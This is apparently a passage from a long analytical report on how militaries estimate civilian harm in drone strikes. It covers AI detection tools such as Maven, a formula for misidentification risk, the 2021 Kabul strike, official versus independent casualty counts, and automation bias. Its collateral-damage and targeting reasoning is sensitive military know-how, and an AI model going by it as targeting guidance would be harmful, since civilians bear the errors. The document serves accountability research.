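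Just Security compares the method with the Allies' estimate of German tank production in the Second World War. Statisticians used serial numbers from captured and damaged tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 a month. Traditional intelligence had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed that it was 245. The comparison is a good argument for using statistics to estimate how many people remain in a sector, but a much weaker one for estimating how many are in a single house, because the statisticians were estimating total production rather than the number of tanks in any one place.

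### Warnings and the Israeli response

According to media reports cited by Just Security, American officers and people inside the Israeli military repeatedly warned senior commanders that the method was inaccurate. The military also rarely counted the civilians killed after a strike, so it had little information for correcting the model.

+972 Magazine asked the army for comment on its 2025 investigation but printed no reply. A strike in Khan Younis that May killed nine of the ten children of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, and fatally wounded her husband. The army did comment on that strike, saying that it had targeted "suspects" and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. The magazine does not report the army's estimate of how many people were in the house.

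Just Security says that the Israeli military has not explicitly addressed the legal issues, but suggests it might argue that nothing better was feasible early in the war, that a rough estimate was preferable to none, and that Hamas's use of human shields made precautions harder. The first two arguments have some force for the opening weeks. They are much less convincing for May 2025, about 19 months into the war, especially as Gaza is only about 25 miles long and Israeli drones watch it around the clock. Just Security reports that the military typically did not use the drones to check who was in a house before bombing it.

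### Detecting civilians in live video

A drone can watch the house itself, so it could correct an estimate that relies on old records or on averages for a whole sector. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, proposed several ways for software to help with this. They work at CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed several thousand incidents of civilian harm. Their main proposals were:

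- Alerts about transient civilians: software watches the area around the target and warns operators when more people appear, because operators who are concentrating on the target may not notice them.
- Alerts about changes since the collateral-damage estimate: software compares the images that analysts used for the estimate with newer ones and points out differences, such as extra vehicles beside a building.
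- Alerts about a mistaken track: software warns that the vehicle the drone is now following is not the one it was following earlier.
- Recognition of protected symbols: software looks for signs such as a red cross or red crescent and alerts the operator or the chain of command.

In the invented truck strike, software that detects transient civilians could flag the motorcyclist turning into the lane. Software that detects changes could flag a car that arrived at the house after the analyst finished the estimate. It would not show how many people came in the car, so the analyst would have to review the earlier video or assume a number.

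An alert also has to arrive while someone can still act on it. If a missile takes 20 seconds to reach the truck and the motorcyclist appears five seconds before impact, the crew has almost no time to see the warning and steer the missile away, assuming it can be steered at all. The alert is more useful before launch, when the operator can wait.

There is little public evidence on how well these tools work. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Australian military field experiments showing that recognition of protected symbols was useful, but they give no figures. In 2022 they saw no military seeking to field tools to protect civilians. Palantir's Target Workbench now offers something close to their first proposal, but its engineers gave Air & Space Forces Magazine no figures on how many civilians it finds or misses. In June 2025, a US Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool that gives live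 recommendations to dynamic targeting teams. The stated aims were to speed up the work and reduce the mental load on staff.

The closest public measurements are the search-and-rescue tests by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, in which detectors missed almost everyone in real night pictures from drones.

### People indoors

The greatest limitation of drone video is that neither ordinary nor thermal cameras can see people through the walls and roof of a house. Analysts have to work out how many are inside from the people who go in and out:

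people inside now = people inside at the start + arrivals − departures

A drone can record arrivals and departures, but usually nobody knows how many people were inside when it started filming. If it films three people entering a house and one leaving between 10 p.m. and midnight, at least two people must be inside. If a family of six was already in bed, there are eight. An analyst who enters "2" in the worksheet is treating the minimum as an estimate. The count of four people filmed entering the house in the truck strike is also a minimum.

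Watching for longer improves the estimate, because a drone that stays until morning may film most of the family going to work or school. But babies, sick people and the very old may not come out at all, and a second door may be out of view. Many of the people who stay indoors are also the least likely to carry phones, so the video and the phone data can produce matching counts that both leave them out.

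Just Security recommends checking statistical estimates against drone footage before a strike. In the clustering example, where whole families stay or leave together, one sighting would change the estimate a lot. If the model listed two people in a house and the drone saw a child in the yard, the analyst should raise the estimate to ten. Seeing no one would justify a much smaller reduction, because people may stay inside for many hours at night or during bombing.

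## What a wrong identification does to the estimate

Even a perfect count of bystanders leaves out the people at the target. An analyst who accepts that a car belongs to a bomber doesn't enter the driver in the casualty worksheet, which covers only civilians. If the driver is in fact an aid worker, the strike may kill only civilians, even though the analyst followed every rule and correctly expected no bystanders to die.

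On 3 May 2023, the US military announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader in Syria. Rescue workers reported that the dead man was Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer. More than a month later, according to Airwars, an American official said "we are no longer confident" that the strike had killed an al-Qaeda leader. The rescuers reported no other victim, so a forecast of zero bystander deaths would have been accurate even if the target was misidentified.

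The Joint Chiefs of Staff state in a footnote that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification", citing "operational feedback" but giving no numbers. Misidentification could cause most incidents without causing most deaths. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the American drone program, went further in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), saying that such incidents are "never a weaponeering problem". "Never" is too strong, because the planners at Hawija had correctly identified a bomb factory.

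### The missing term

The harm that the estimate leaves out is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that the identification is right, C the expected number of bystander deaths, and T the number of people the strike would kill at the target. If the identification is right, the expected number of civilian deaths is C. If it is wrong, the people at the target are civilians too, and the number is C + T. Weighting each case by its probability gives:

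expected civilian deaths = p × C + (1 − p) × (C + T) = C + (1 − p)T

A collateral-damage estimate covers only C, the expected number of bystander deaths. Suppose identifications are right 90% of the time, no bystanders are at risk and each strike kills five people at the target. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 per strike. In 200 such strikes, about 20 would hit the wrong people and kill about 100 civilians, although the estimate for every strike was zero.

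| Chance identification is right (p) | Bystander deaths (C) | Killed at target (T) | Expected civilian deaths per strike | In 200 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 240 |

The last two rows show the invented truck strike with the small missile, assuming two men are in the truck. At p = 0.7, misidentification adds 0.6 expected deaths, as many as the danger to the family next door. Replacing the large bomb with the small missile cuts C from 2.4 to 0.6, but any weapon that destroys the truck will probably kill both men, so the 0.6 from misidentification remains.

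The formula assumes, among other things, that p is the actual frequency of correct identifications. The truck's confidence score of 0.82 cannot be used as p because it applies only to the label.

The formula also assumes that everyone at the target is a fighter if the identification is right and a civilian if it is wrong. But a real fighter may have his children in the car, and the analyst should then count them in C. A check of the area around the target can miss such people. In a file on an air strike against Islamic State, the U.S. military (2022) recorded that someone gave a "green light" on collateral concerns because nearby civilians were outside the hazard area. A surveillance controller said that there had been children in the compound before the first strike.

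The total of 100 deaths is an average. If the errors are independent, the number of mistaken strikes would be between 12 and 28 about 19 times in 20, which means 60 to 140 deaths. If many of the identifications came from the same informant or the same faulty rule, the average would stay the same but the range would be much wider.

Anyone who knew p could predict that about 20 strikes would be mistaken, though not which ones. This supports part of the argument in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, where the philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale object to treating civilian deaths from such strikes as unavoidable accidents. They cite the political scientist Neta Crawford's finding that civilian killings rose and fell as American rules and procedures changed.

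### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The best-documented mistaken drone strike took place during the American evacuation of Kabul. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led the American command for the region, said in a briefing that leaders at the airport and the team directing the strike had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before it (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, but the Corolla is the most common car on Afghan roads.

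Up to six Reaper drones watched a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K planners. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m., and the strike cell followed it for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

The table combines McKenzie's timeline with details from three other accounts. Air & Space Forces Magazine covered a briefing by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who led the official review. Airwars quotes from the released pages of an earlier military investigation, and Common Dreams (2021) relays The New York Times' findings about the water.

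| Time | What the drones filmed | Why it seemed hostile | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Men collect a bag at the compound | The airport attack had involved a computer bag | An aid worker had picked up a laptop bag |
| 11:19 a.m. | Men unload bags and jugs at another compound | A report arrived at about this time that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | Ahmadi's employer had an office there |
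| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men load the boot, "carefully" and "gingerly" according to one official | The strike cell took the cargo for explosives | Ahmadi had filled containers with water |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a courtyard and a man approaches | The strike cell took him for a co-conspirator | The car had reached Ahmadi's home |
| 4:53 p.m. | A large fireball follows the missile's impact | It suggested explosives in the car | A propane tank had probably ignited |

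People made all these interpretations, and no published official finding attributes any of them to software. Said blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

An act is evidence of hostility only if a bomber is more likely to do it than an innocent driver. Suppose analysts start with a 10% chance that a car is hostile, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then see five ambiguous acts over eight hours. If they assume a bomber is three times as likely as an innocent driver to do each one, the odds rise to 243 to 9, a probability of 96%. But if an aid worker would be just as likely as a bomber to do all five, the correct probability is still 10%.

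McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, because the team had watched the car for eight hours. He also said there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, since one day's video cannot show what a driver normally does. The loading that looked suspicious was typical of Ahmadi's working day, so several days of video might have made it look routine. American-led forces made a similar mistake in Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016. According to Airwars, they watched a building for six hours, then killed at least seven civilians whom they wrongly believed to be carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. That campaign used both drones and crewed aircraft.

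Officials have published no casualty estimate for Kabul, but McKenzie said the strike cell was convinced the area was clear of civilians. It reported two adult men, one inside the car and one outside, and considered both hostile. It waited until the car was stationary and used a single Hellfire missile, set to explode inside the vehicle. Major General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, approved the launch, according to Janes. These precautions reduce the danger to bystanders, but they do not protect a misidentified driver.

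Said's review found that a child was visible on video in the compound from two minutes before the launch. CBS News reported that nobody noticed the child in real time. According to the earlier investigation, trees and an overhang in the courtyard limited the view. CNN's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle* reports that operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes, but McKenzie's times leave only two minutes between the car's arrival and the impact.

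The missile killed three men and seven children. According to CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, the men were Ahmadi, his 20-year-old son Zamir and his 30-year-old cousin Naser. Two of the children were also Ahmadi's, aged 16 and 10. The other five were between two and seven.

The U.S. Department of Defense's fact sheet on Said's review, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), lists two separate errors. The car and its occupant were no threat, and the assessment of who was in the target area was wrong. With T = 2 and C = 0, the formula predicts only two civilian deaths even if the identification is certainly wrong. The other eight people died because the strike cell had not counted them.

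These errors were probably connected. If a supposed bomber's car belongs to an ordinary family, it is more likely to be parked among children, so C is higher when the identification is wrong. Suppose a strike would kill no bystanders in a real bomber's courtyard but eight in a family's. At p = 0.9, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.1 × (2 + 8), or 1.0. The simple formula, with C fixed at zero, gives only 0.2.

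Said thought that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the mistake was linking it to that house and car. He also said that American forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been following.

The military corrected its count of civilian deaths much faster than its identification of the target. Some of those involved learned within about 25 minutes that civilians had been in the courtyard, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. But on 1 September General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still called the strike "righteous" and said it had killed an ISIS facilitator. McKenzie acknowledged on 17 September that Ahmadi was probably not linked to ISIS-K, after journalists had identified Ahmadi and retraced his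 day.

### Barisha, 26 October 2019

Crewed helicopters carried out the earlier attack near Barisha, Syria, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. In that attack, Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that people had missed. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, were driving their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat home in a van. Barakat told NPR (2020) that they had bought coffee on the road and "were having fun" when the helicopters arrived. Both cousins died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

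According to Shabibi, the raid was about 300 metres away, and most American surveillance was trained on Baghdadi's compound. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book, and Shabibi cites no released military document that confirms it.

The military first claimed that its helicopters had come under fire from the van, according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon later called the men combatants who had ignored warning shots. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* reports that a 14-page internal review considered evidence from NPR and Airwars and concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians.

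NPR sued for the documents and obtained a redacted copy. *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi* reports that the copy shows troops fired the warning shots only seconds before the attack. A warning helps distinguish attackers from civilians only if a civilian has time to understand it and stop. If neither an attacker nor a civilian could react in a few seconds, the van's failure to stop is almost no evidence of who was inside.

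The Pentagon said in 2024 that it was investigating again, but it never released the results. A commander in the middle of a night raid had reason to worry about an approaching van, but in its account to NPR the military gave no evidence that the men were combatants. Barakat has consistently described an ordinary drive home from work.

The attack may not have required a collateral-damage estimate. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon official who examined photos of the shrapnel for NPR (2019), concluded that the damage could have come only from Hydra-70 rockets. These are 2.75 inches in diameter, and the Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction exempts helicopter rockets of that size. A formal estimate would still have left out the three men if the analyst had accepted that they were hostile.

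When software finds more vehicles, as Maven reportedly did here, people have to make more judgements about who is inside them. If better detection raised the number of strikes from 200 to 300 while p stayed at 0.9 and T at five, the estimate for each strike would not change, but total expected civilian deaths from misidentification would rise from 100 to 150.

### One figure or two

A targeting system could add the risk of misidentification to the bystander estimate and show the commander the total. This would at least stop the screen from showing zero when there is a real chance that everyone at the target is a civilian. It would also let commanders compare strikes on a single scale.

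A single total of expected civilian deaths would not show commanders how to reduce the risk. An expected 0.5 civilian deaths could mean that the target's identity is certain and a neighbour has an even chance of being killed. Using a smaller weapon or waiting until the neighbour leaves might solve that problem. The same 0.5 could mean a 10% chance that five people in a car are all civilians, in which case the commander needs better evidence about the car. The review of the Kabul strike recommended separate changes for the two problems, one to reduce confirmation bias and another to improve checks for civilians.

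A single total also makes weak identifications look acceptable when few people are at the target. Suppose a force allows strikes with fewer than one expected civilian death. Killing a man alone in a field who has a 50% chance of being a fighter would count as 0.5 expected civilian deaths, so the strike would be allowed. To prevent this, the force would also need to require a minimum probability that the target is a fighter, however low the total was.

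Two figures are therefore better, and American files already record the two judgements separately. In a file from the campaign against Islamic State, the U.S. military (2022) stated with "moderate confidence" that a building was a safe house and possibly a car-bomb factory, and gave the collateral-damage estimate in a separate paragraph. But "moderate confidence" has no number attached. If it meant 70% and five people were inside, misidentification alone would add 1.5 expected civilian deaths.

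It is difficult to estimate p because forces seldom learn the true status of everyone they kill. Even without a value for p, a system could show the effect of a mistake by displaying a line beside the bystander estimate, such as "If this identification is wrong, at least two more civilians will die." In Kabul, those two would have been the men whom the strike cell had seen but not counted as civilians.

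## How estimated harm compares with recorded harm

Casualty estimates can be checked against the number of civilians killed or injured, but the US military does not seem to have done this for its own method. A 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis of CNA, quoted in Defense Daily, concluded that the formal estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data". A study for the Joint Staff had recommended such a check in 2010. In January 2021 Lewis still did not know how well the DCIDE software works, and the Pentagon had released nothing on the question. The public evidence therefore consists of partial substitutes for a proper test.

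### What a proper test needs

Testers would need the estimate that the commander saw for each strike, saved before launch. They would also need a count of the dead and injured that did not rely on the same drone video, because a camera that missed a family inside a building will probably also miss their bodies in the rubble.

Finally, researchers would have to choose strikes without considering their outcomes, for example by drawing 200 at random from a complete log. Suppose 1,000 strikes had a forecast of zero civilian deaths and 50 of them killed civilians. A researcher who studied just those 50 would find every forecast wrong, although the method failed in only 5% of the 1,000 strikes.

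Testers could then measure the forecasts' bias, which is the average gap between forecast and recorded deaths, and their calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if strikes with the same forecast kill that many civilians on average. In this invented set of 100 strikes, the forecasts have no overall bias but are badly calibrated.

| Forecast per strike | Strikes | Deaths forecast | Deaths recorded | Recorded per strike |
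|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 24 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0.4 |

The estimated and recorded death totals match, but most of the deaths came from strikes that commanders approved believing nobody would die. A single strike would not have revealed the problem, because a forecast of 0.6 deaths can be correct whether the strike kills nobody or four people.

### Why zeros are hard to check

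Many real forecasts are zeros. Under the American method, a strike rated "low" at levels 1 to 4 normally gets no casualty figure, which means only that the analyst knew of nothing civilian inside the hazard area. The missing figure is easy to mistake for a forecast of zero.

A forecast of zero civilian deaths can only be wrong by being too low, and it may take many strikes to reveal the error. According to New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes*, US Africa Command assessed that its first 14 strikes in Somalia that year killed about 76 fighters and no civilians. Even if those assessments were perfect, 14 strikes would be too few to show that the risk was low. If each strike had a one-in-ten chance of killing civilians, there would still be about a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) that 14 strikes killed none.

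The assessments may also miss deaths. If staff forecast zero deaths, look only briefly at the wreckage and record zero, their forecast will appear correct even if people died. Israel's military rarely counted the dead after a strike, so it could not have found the errors in its forecasts either.

Cut-offs for expected civilian harm also bias the estimates. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, reports that the Dutch would carry out only strikes with an expected civilian toll of zero. When planners rework a strike until it meets such a limit, as they did before Hawija, part of the reduction in expected harm is real, but the rest may come from choosing the version whose errors happen to make it look safest.

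### The Pentagon's casualty files

Khan comes closest to comparing forecasts with outcomes. Through information requests and lawsuits, Khan's newspaper obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Both drones and crewed aircraft carried out the strikes. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning it considered the strike more likely than not to have caused civilian casualties.

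Reporters visited 60 of the credible sites and about three dozen others. In 35 credible cases they found the exact point of impact and people who had been there, and they checked deaths against certificates, identity cards and hospital records.

Some files include the estimate of civilian deaths made before the strike. Planners expected none at Hawija, where the military's investigation put the toll at up to 70. They also expected none from a preplanned strike on a supposed Islamic State headquarters in Mosul in January 2017, which killed 16 civilians. The military at first rejected the report of civilian deaths in Mosul after reviewing 82 seconds of video, but accepted it in 2020.

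The causes of harm looked different from the ground:

| Cause | Share of cases in military files | Share of cases at visited sites | Share of deaths and injuries at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians misidentified as fighters | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Civilians not detected | About 20% | 37% | Nearly three quarters |

The categories overlap, since one strike can go wrong in several ways. Secondary explosions, which the American method leaves out, caused half the deaths and injuries at the visited sites. People who entered the target area after launch were involved in more than half the credible cases but made up only 10% of acknowledged casualties. Most of the harm thus came from wrong inputs and hazards the method excludes, so more exact blast tables would not have prevented it.

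Lewis had predicted that military reports would undercount misidentification, because staff who believe the dead were fighters have no reason to report civilian deaths. He and a colleague also cited research that ranked misidentification as one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in American military operations.

The files cannot be used to calculate an error rate for forecasts. Each file began with a report of civilian harm, so the files can show estimates that were too low but hardly ever ones that were too high. A strike that was expected to kill five civilians and killed none would not prompt such a report. The visited sites were also not a random sample of strikes.

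### Why official and independent counts differ

The recorded harm is also in dispute. In about 37% of the credible cases, the military was responding to earlier ground investigations by journalists or aid and rights groups, and its death tolls roughly matched theirs. In the other cases, Khan found nearly twice as many civilian deaths as the military had acknowledged. Military investigators visited the site in one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

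Congress ordered an outside review of the Pentagon's civilian casualty procedures, which RAND, an American research organisation, carried out with CNA. For the resulting report, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including officials, military planners and NGO staff, and collected assessments and strike data. They concluded that air campaigns have an inherent problem detecting civilian harm, particularly in strikes on buildings. They also found that the military demanded stronger evidence than its "more likely than not" standard implies. They cite an earlier Joint Staff review, which found that outside reports were the source for 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017.

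Poor records make it harder still to match forecasts with outcomes. In RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), an American officer says data is missing but adds, "I can't tell you how much." In one case, an official had to fly to another country to watch the video of a strike.

Official and independent totals can differ enormously. In the table, the figures for the campaign against Islamic State come from Airwars, and those for 2019 come from *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022). The Somalia figures come from a Guardian report relayed in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*, and the Yemen figures from Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Most rows cover strikes by crewed aircraft as well as drones.

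| Strikes | Official figure | Independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, campaign against Islamic State | 1,417 deaths | At least 8,300 deaths |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 casualties | 490 to 1,118 casualties |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 casualties | 559 casualties |
| Somalia, all years to mid-2026 | 6 deaths | Up to 170 deaths |
| Ras Isa port, Yemen, April 2025 | 80 deaths | At least 84 deaths |
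| House in Sanaa, Yemen, April 2025 | 5 deaths | 3 to 4 deaths |

The two sides nearly agree in the last two rows, where both examined the same attack, and the official figure for Sanaa is higher. For the 2025 Yemen campaign, the Pentagon accepted 153 deaths in three incidents, while Airwars counted at least 224 in at least 30 incidents. Most of that gap comes from incidents for which the Pentagon accepted no deaths.

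Africa Command's early record in Somalia fits this pattern. In February 2020 it acknowledged only two civilian casualties there in more than a decade. Yet its internal documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. The command had not accepted those allegations.

Independent counts also have errors, because news reports sometimes exaggerate the toll of well-known attacks and miss attacks in places reporters can't reach. But RAND examined the procedures of both Airwars and the military, and one of its researchers told Tritten that Airwars' were "very rigorous" and the military's were flawed by comparison. The independent totals are the better guide to the scale of harm, though they aren't exact.

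### Drone strikes in Pakistan

American drone strikes in Pakistan are among the most closely tracked. In February 2013 the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee said that drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen together typically caused single-digit civilian casualties each year. Nine a year would total 90 over ten years. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016), a collection of CNA studies, compares such statements with three outside counts of civilian deaths in Pakistan from 2004 to 2013. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British media organisation, counted at least 416, and New America counted 258. The Pakistani government told a UN investigator that it had confirmed at least 400 and thought another 200 probable.

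New America's figure is low partly because it put at least 198 more of the dead in a separate "unknown" category. International law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Counting these people as civilians raises the minimum to 456. The American figures could also be low if staff recorded misidentified civilians as fighters.

The same data are the best evidence that harm per strike can fall. By the Bureau's count, 64% of strikes before 2008 killed civilians, compared with 34% in 2008 and 2009 and about 13% from 2010. Better surveillance and more accurate weapons may have contributed to the fall, but other things changed over the same period.

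### The "near certainty" rule

In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced that strikes outside declared war zones would require near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured. The earlier standard was "reasonable certainty". In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tried to measure the stricter rule's effect in Pakistan, using the midpoint of the Bureau's high and low counts.

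They used regression discontinuity, which fits one trend line to monthly civilian deaths before a chosen date and another to those after it, then measures the jump between the lines at that date. The researchers set the date at July 2011, almost two years before the speech. Former officials had told them that the rule was already in use by then, and a statistical search found a break in the data at the same point.

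The paper's main estimate is about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month, or two fewer per strike. It found no matching abrupt change in the number of strikes or of fighters killed, which counts against the idea that deaths fell simply because there were fewer attacks. A simulation that assumed the earlier toll would otherwise have continued estimated that 320 deaths were avoided.

The evidence for a sudden break is weaker than those figures suggest. Under the more cautious of the paper's statistical tests, a jump as large as the monthly one would arise by chance about 7% of the time. With a four-year window on each side of the date, the figure is 14%. The researchers found no significant break when they plotted strikes individually. They also chose the date partly by searching for a break, so finding one there is less surprising. The method gives the most weight to the months nearest the date,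 and the strike at Datta Khel, which killed about 40 people, came only four months before it.

The study has no comparison country where the rule stayed the same. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that militants may have changed their behaviour, and that the most dangerous ones were already dead, which could have given operators more time to wait for a clear shot. CNA's figures suggest that the improvement had begun before 2011.

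The rule can also be read as a forecast, since an official who approves a strike under it is predicting that no civilian will be hurt. These are the Bureau's midpoint figures for each period:

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to the May 2013 speech | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After the speech | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

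If the near-certainty rule was fully in force from July 2011, officials were much too confident for the first two years. The later figure is close to what the rule requires. A stricter rule probably reduced deaths, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

### Whether better surveillance lowers harm

Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that RAND's study of the 2017 battle for Raqqa found a lack of good intelligence to be one of the main causes of civilian casualties. Khan found that analysts had sometimes checked for civilians with as little as 11 seconds of video, often because surveillance drones were scarce. In one Mosul case, operators twice called off a launch when they saw civilians come into view, but the eventual strike killed a man pushing a cart.

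Lewis and Vavrichek, however, report that drone strikes in Afghanistan were more likely to cause civilian casualties than several other forms of attack, including strikes by crewed aircraft. In Yemen, 69 confirmed drone strikes killed at least 124 civilians, or 1.8 per strike, while 107 other operations killed 28, or 0.26 per operation.

The Yemen comparison is weak because the drone figures probably include an attack that most accounts attribute to cruise missiles. One attack in 2009 killed 44 of these civilians, more than the total for all the "other" operations, so it must be counted among the drone strikes. It was probably the attack on al-Majalah, where missiles and cluster bombs hit a family's tents, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. Without that attack, drone strikes still killed an average of about 1.2 civilians each.

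Another problem is that the "other" group includes attacks whose method nobody could establish. Reporters investigate an attack more thoroughly if it kills many civilians, and are then more likely to confirm that a drone carried it out. CNA calls the Yemen result tentative.

Lewis and Vavrichek explain the Afghan result by arguing that harm depends on the whole process, including training, planning and learning from mistakes, and that a precise aircraft can't make up for a poor process. Lewis also told Khan that the military uses precise weapons for attacks it would once have ruled out, such as strikes in city streets. Total deaths could then rise even if precision reduces the harm from each attack. For example, if deaths per strike halved and the number of strikes tripled, total deaths would rise by 50%.

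### Somalia before and after Maven

The only before-and-after figures for AI in targeting come from Somalia, where Maven's software arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi's analysis, published jointly with The Intercept, compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts.

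| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths tripled mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

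The rise in deaths per strike could be partly chance. The rates correspond to about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If strikes are independent, a gap that large would arise roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Looser rules for strikes are also a strong rival explanation. Earlier in 2017, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve them. These changes would probably lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike with or without new software. They also took effect before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules.

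Special operators there disconnected the software when it first arrived, so some of the "after" strikes may have involved no AI.

The strike counts are also uncertain. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) found 329 likely American strikes on militants in Airwars' Somalia data, of which Africa Command had claimed 245. The other 84 could be undeclared military strikes, CIA strikes or strikes by another country. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019, so recording practices may have changed partway through the "after" period.

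Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise and does not claim that Maven caused it. The narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is sound for Somalia. Asked about the findings, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny reports no figures to support this.

### Strikes with and without AI

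No public study appears to compare strikes made with and without AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept concluded that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases.

A list of AI-assisted strikes would not by itself show whether the software changes how many civilians are killed. Commanders may use the software most when targets are numerous and time is short, and such strikes could kill more civilians whatever tools the staff had. A force could avoid this problem by giving targeting teams a new tool at different times, in random order, and keeping the strike rules the same for all of them. People who did not know which teams had the tool would then have to count the dead.

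## How people review and approve what the system reports

Software affects how many civilians a strike kills only if people act on its output, and armed forces stress that a person always decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, says that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". On the Democracy Now! programme that played his remarks in August 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute responded that people under the pressure of war often approve a recommendation without looking for other evidence, which researchers call automation bias. How much human review adds depends largely on what the approver can see and how long they have to examine it.

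### What the approver sees

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the approval chain in the Maven Smart System as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it in exercises. Software highlights images for an intelligence analyst to review. A request then goes to the people who choose among targets, then to a firing unit, and after the strike back to analysts who examine the damage. The system can tailor each screen to the user's role and security clearance, so an officer late in the chain may be unable to open the source behind a claim.

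Probasco leaves out operational details because the system is in use, and the exact layout of the approval screen isn't public. For the truck in the invented strike, the commander might see the items on the left of this table but not the details on the right.

| On the screen | What may lie behind it |
|---|---|
| A still picture of the truck in the yard | The picture is 14 minutes old |
| "Vehicle with launcher", 0.82 | The software scored "truck with cargo" at 0.74 for the same object |
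| Civilians: 4 | The camera filmed four people going in, and nobody knows who was already inside |
| Expected deaths: 0.6 | The figure would be 1.5 if ten people were inside |
| Recommended: small missile | The software compared weapons but never considered waiting |

If the detector gives an object a second label, that label could change the commander's mind, but the detector normally deletes overlapping boxes before anyone sees them. The recommendation also narrows the choice, because showing the commander two missiles encourages picking one, although refusing both may be better.

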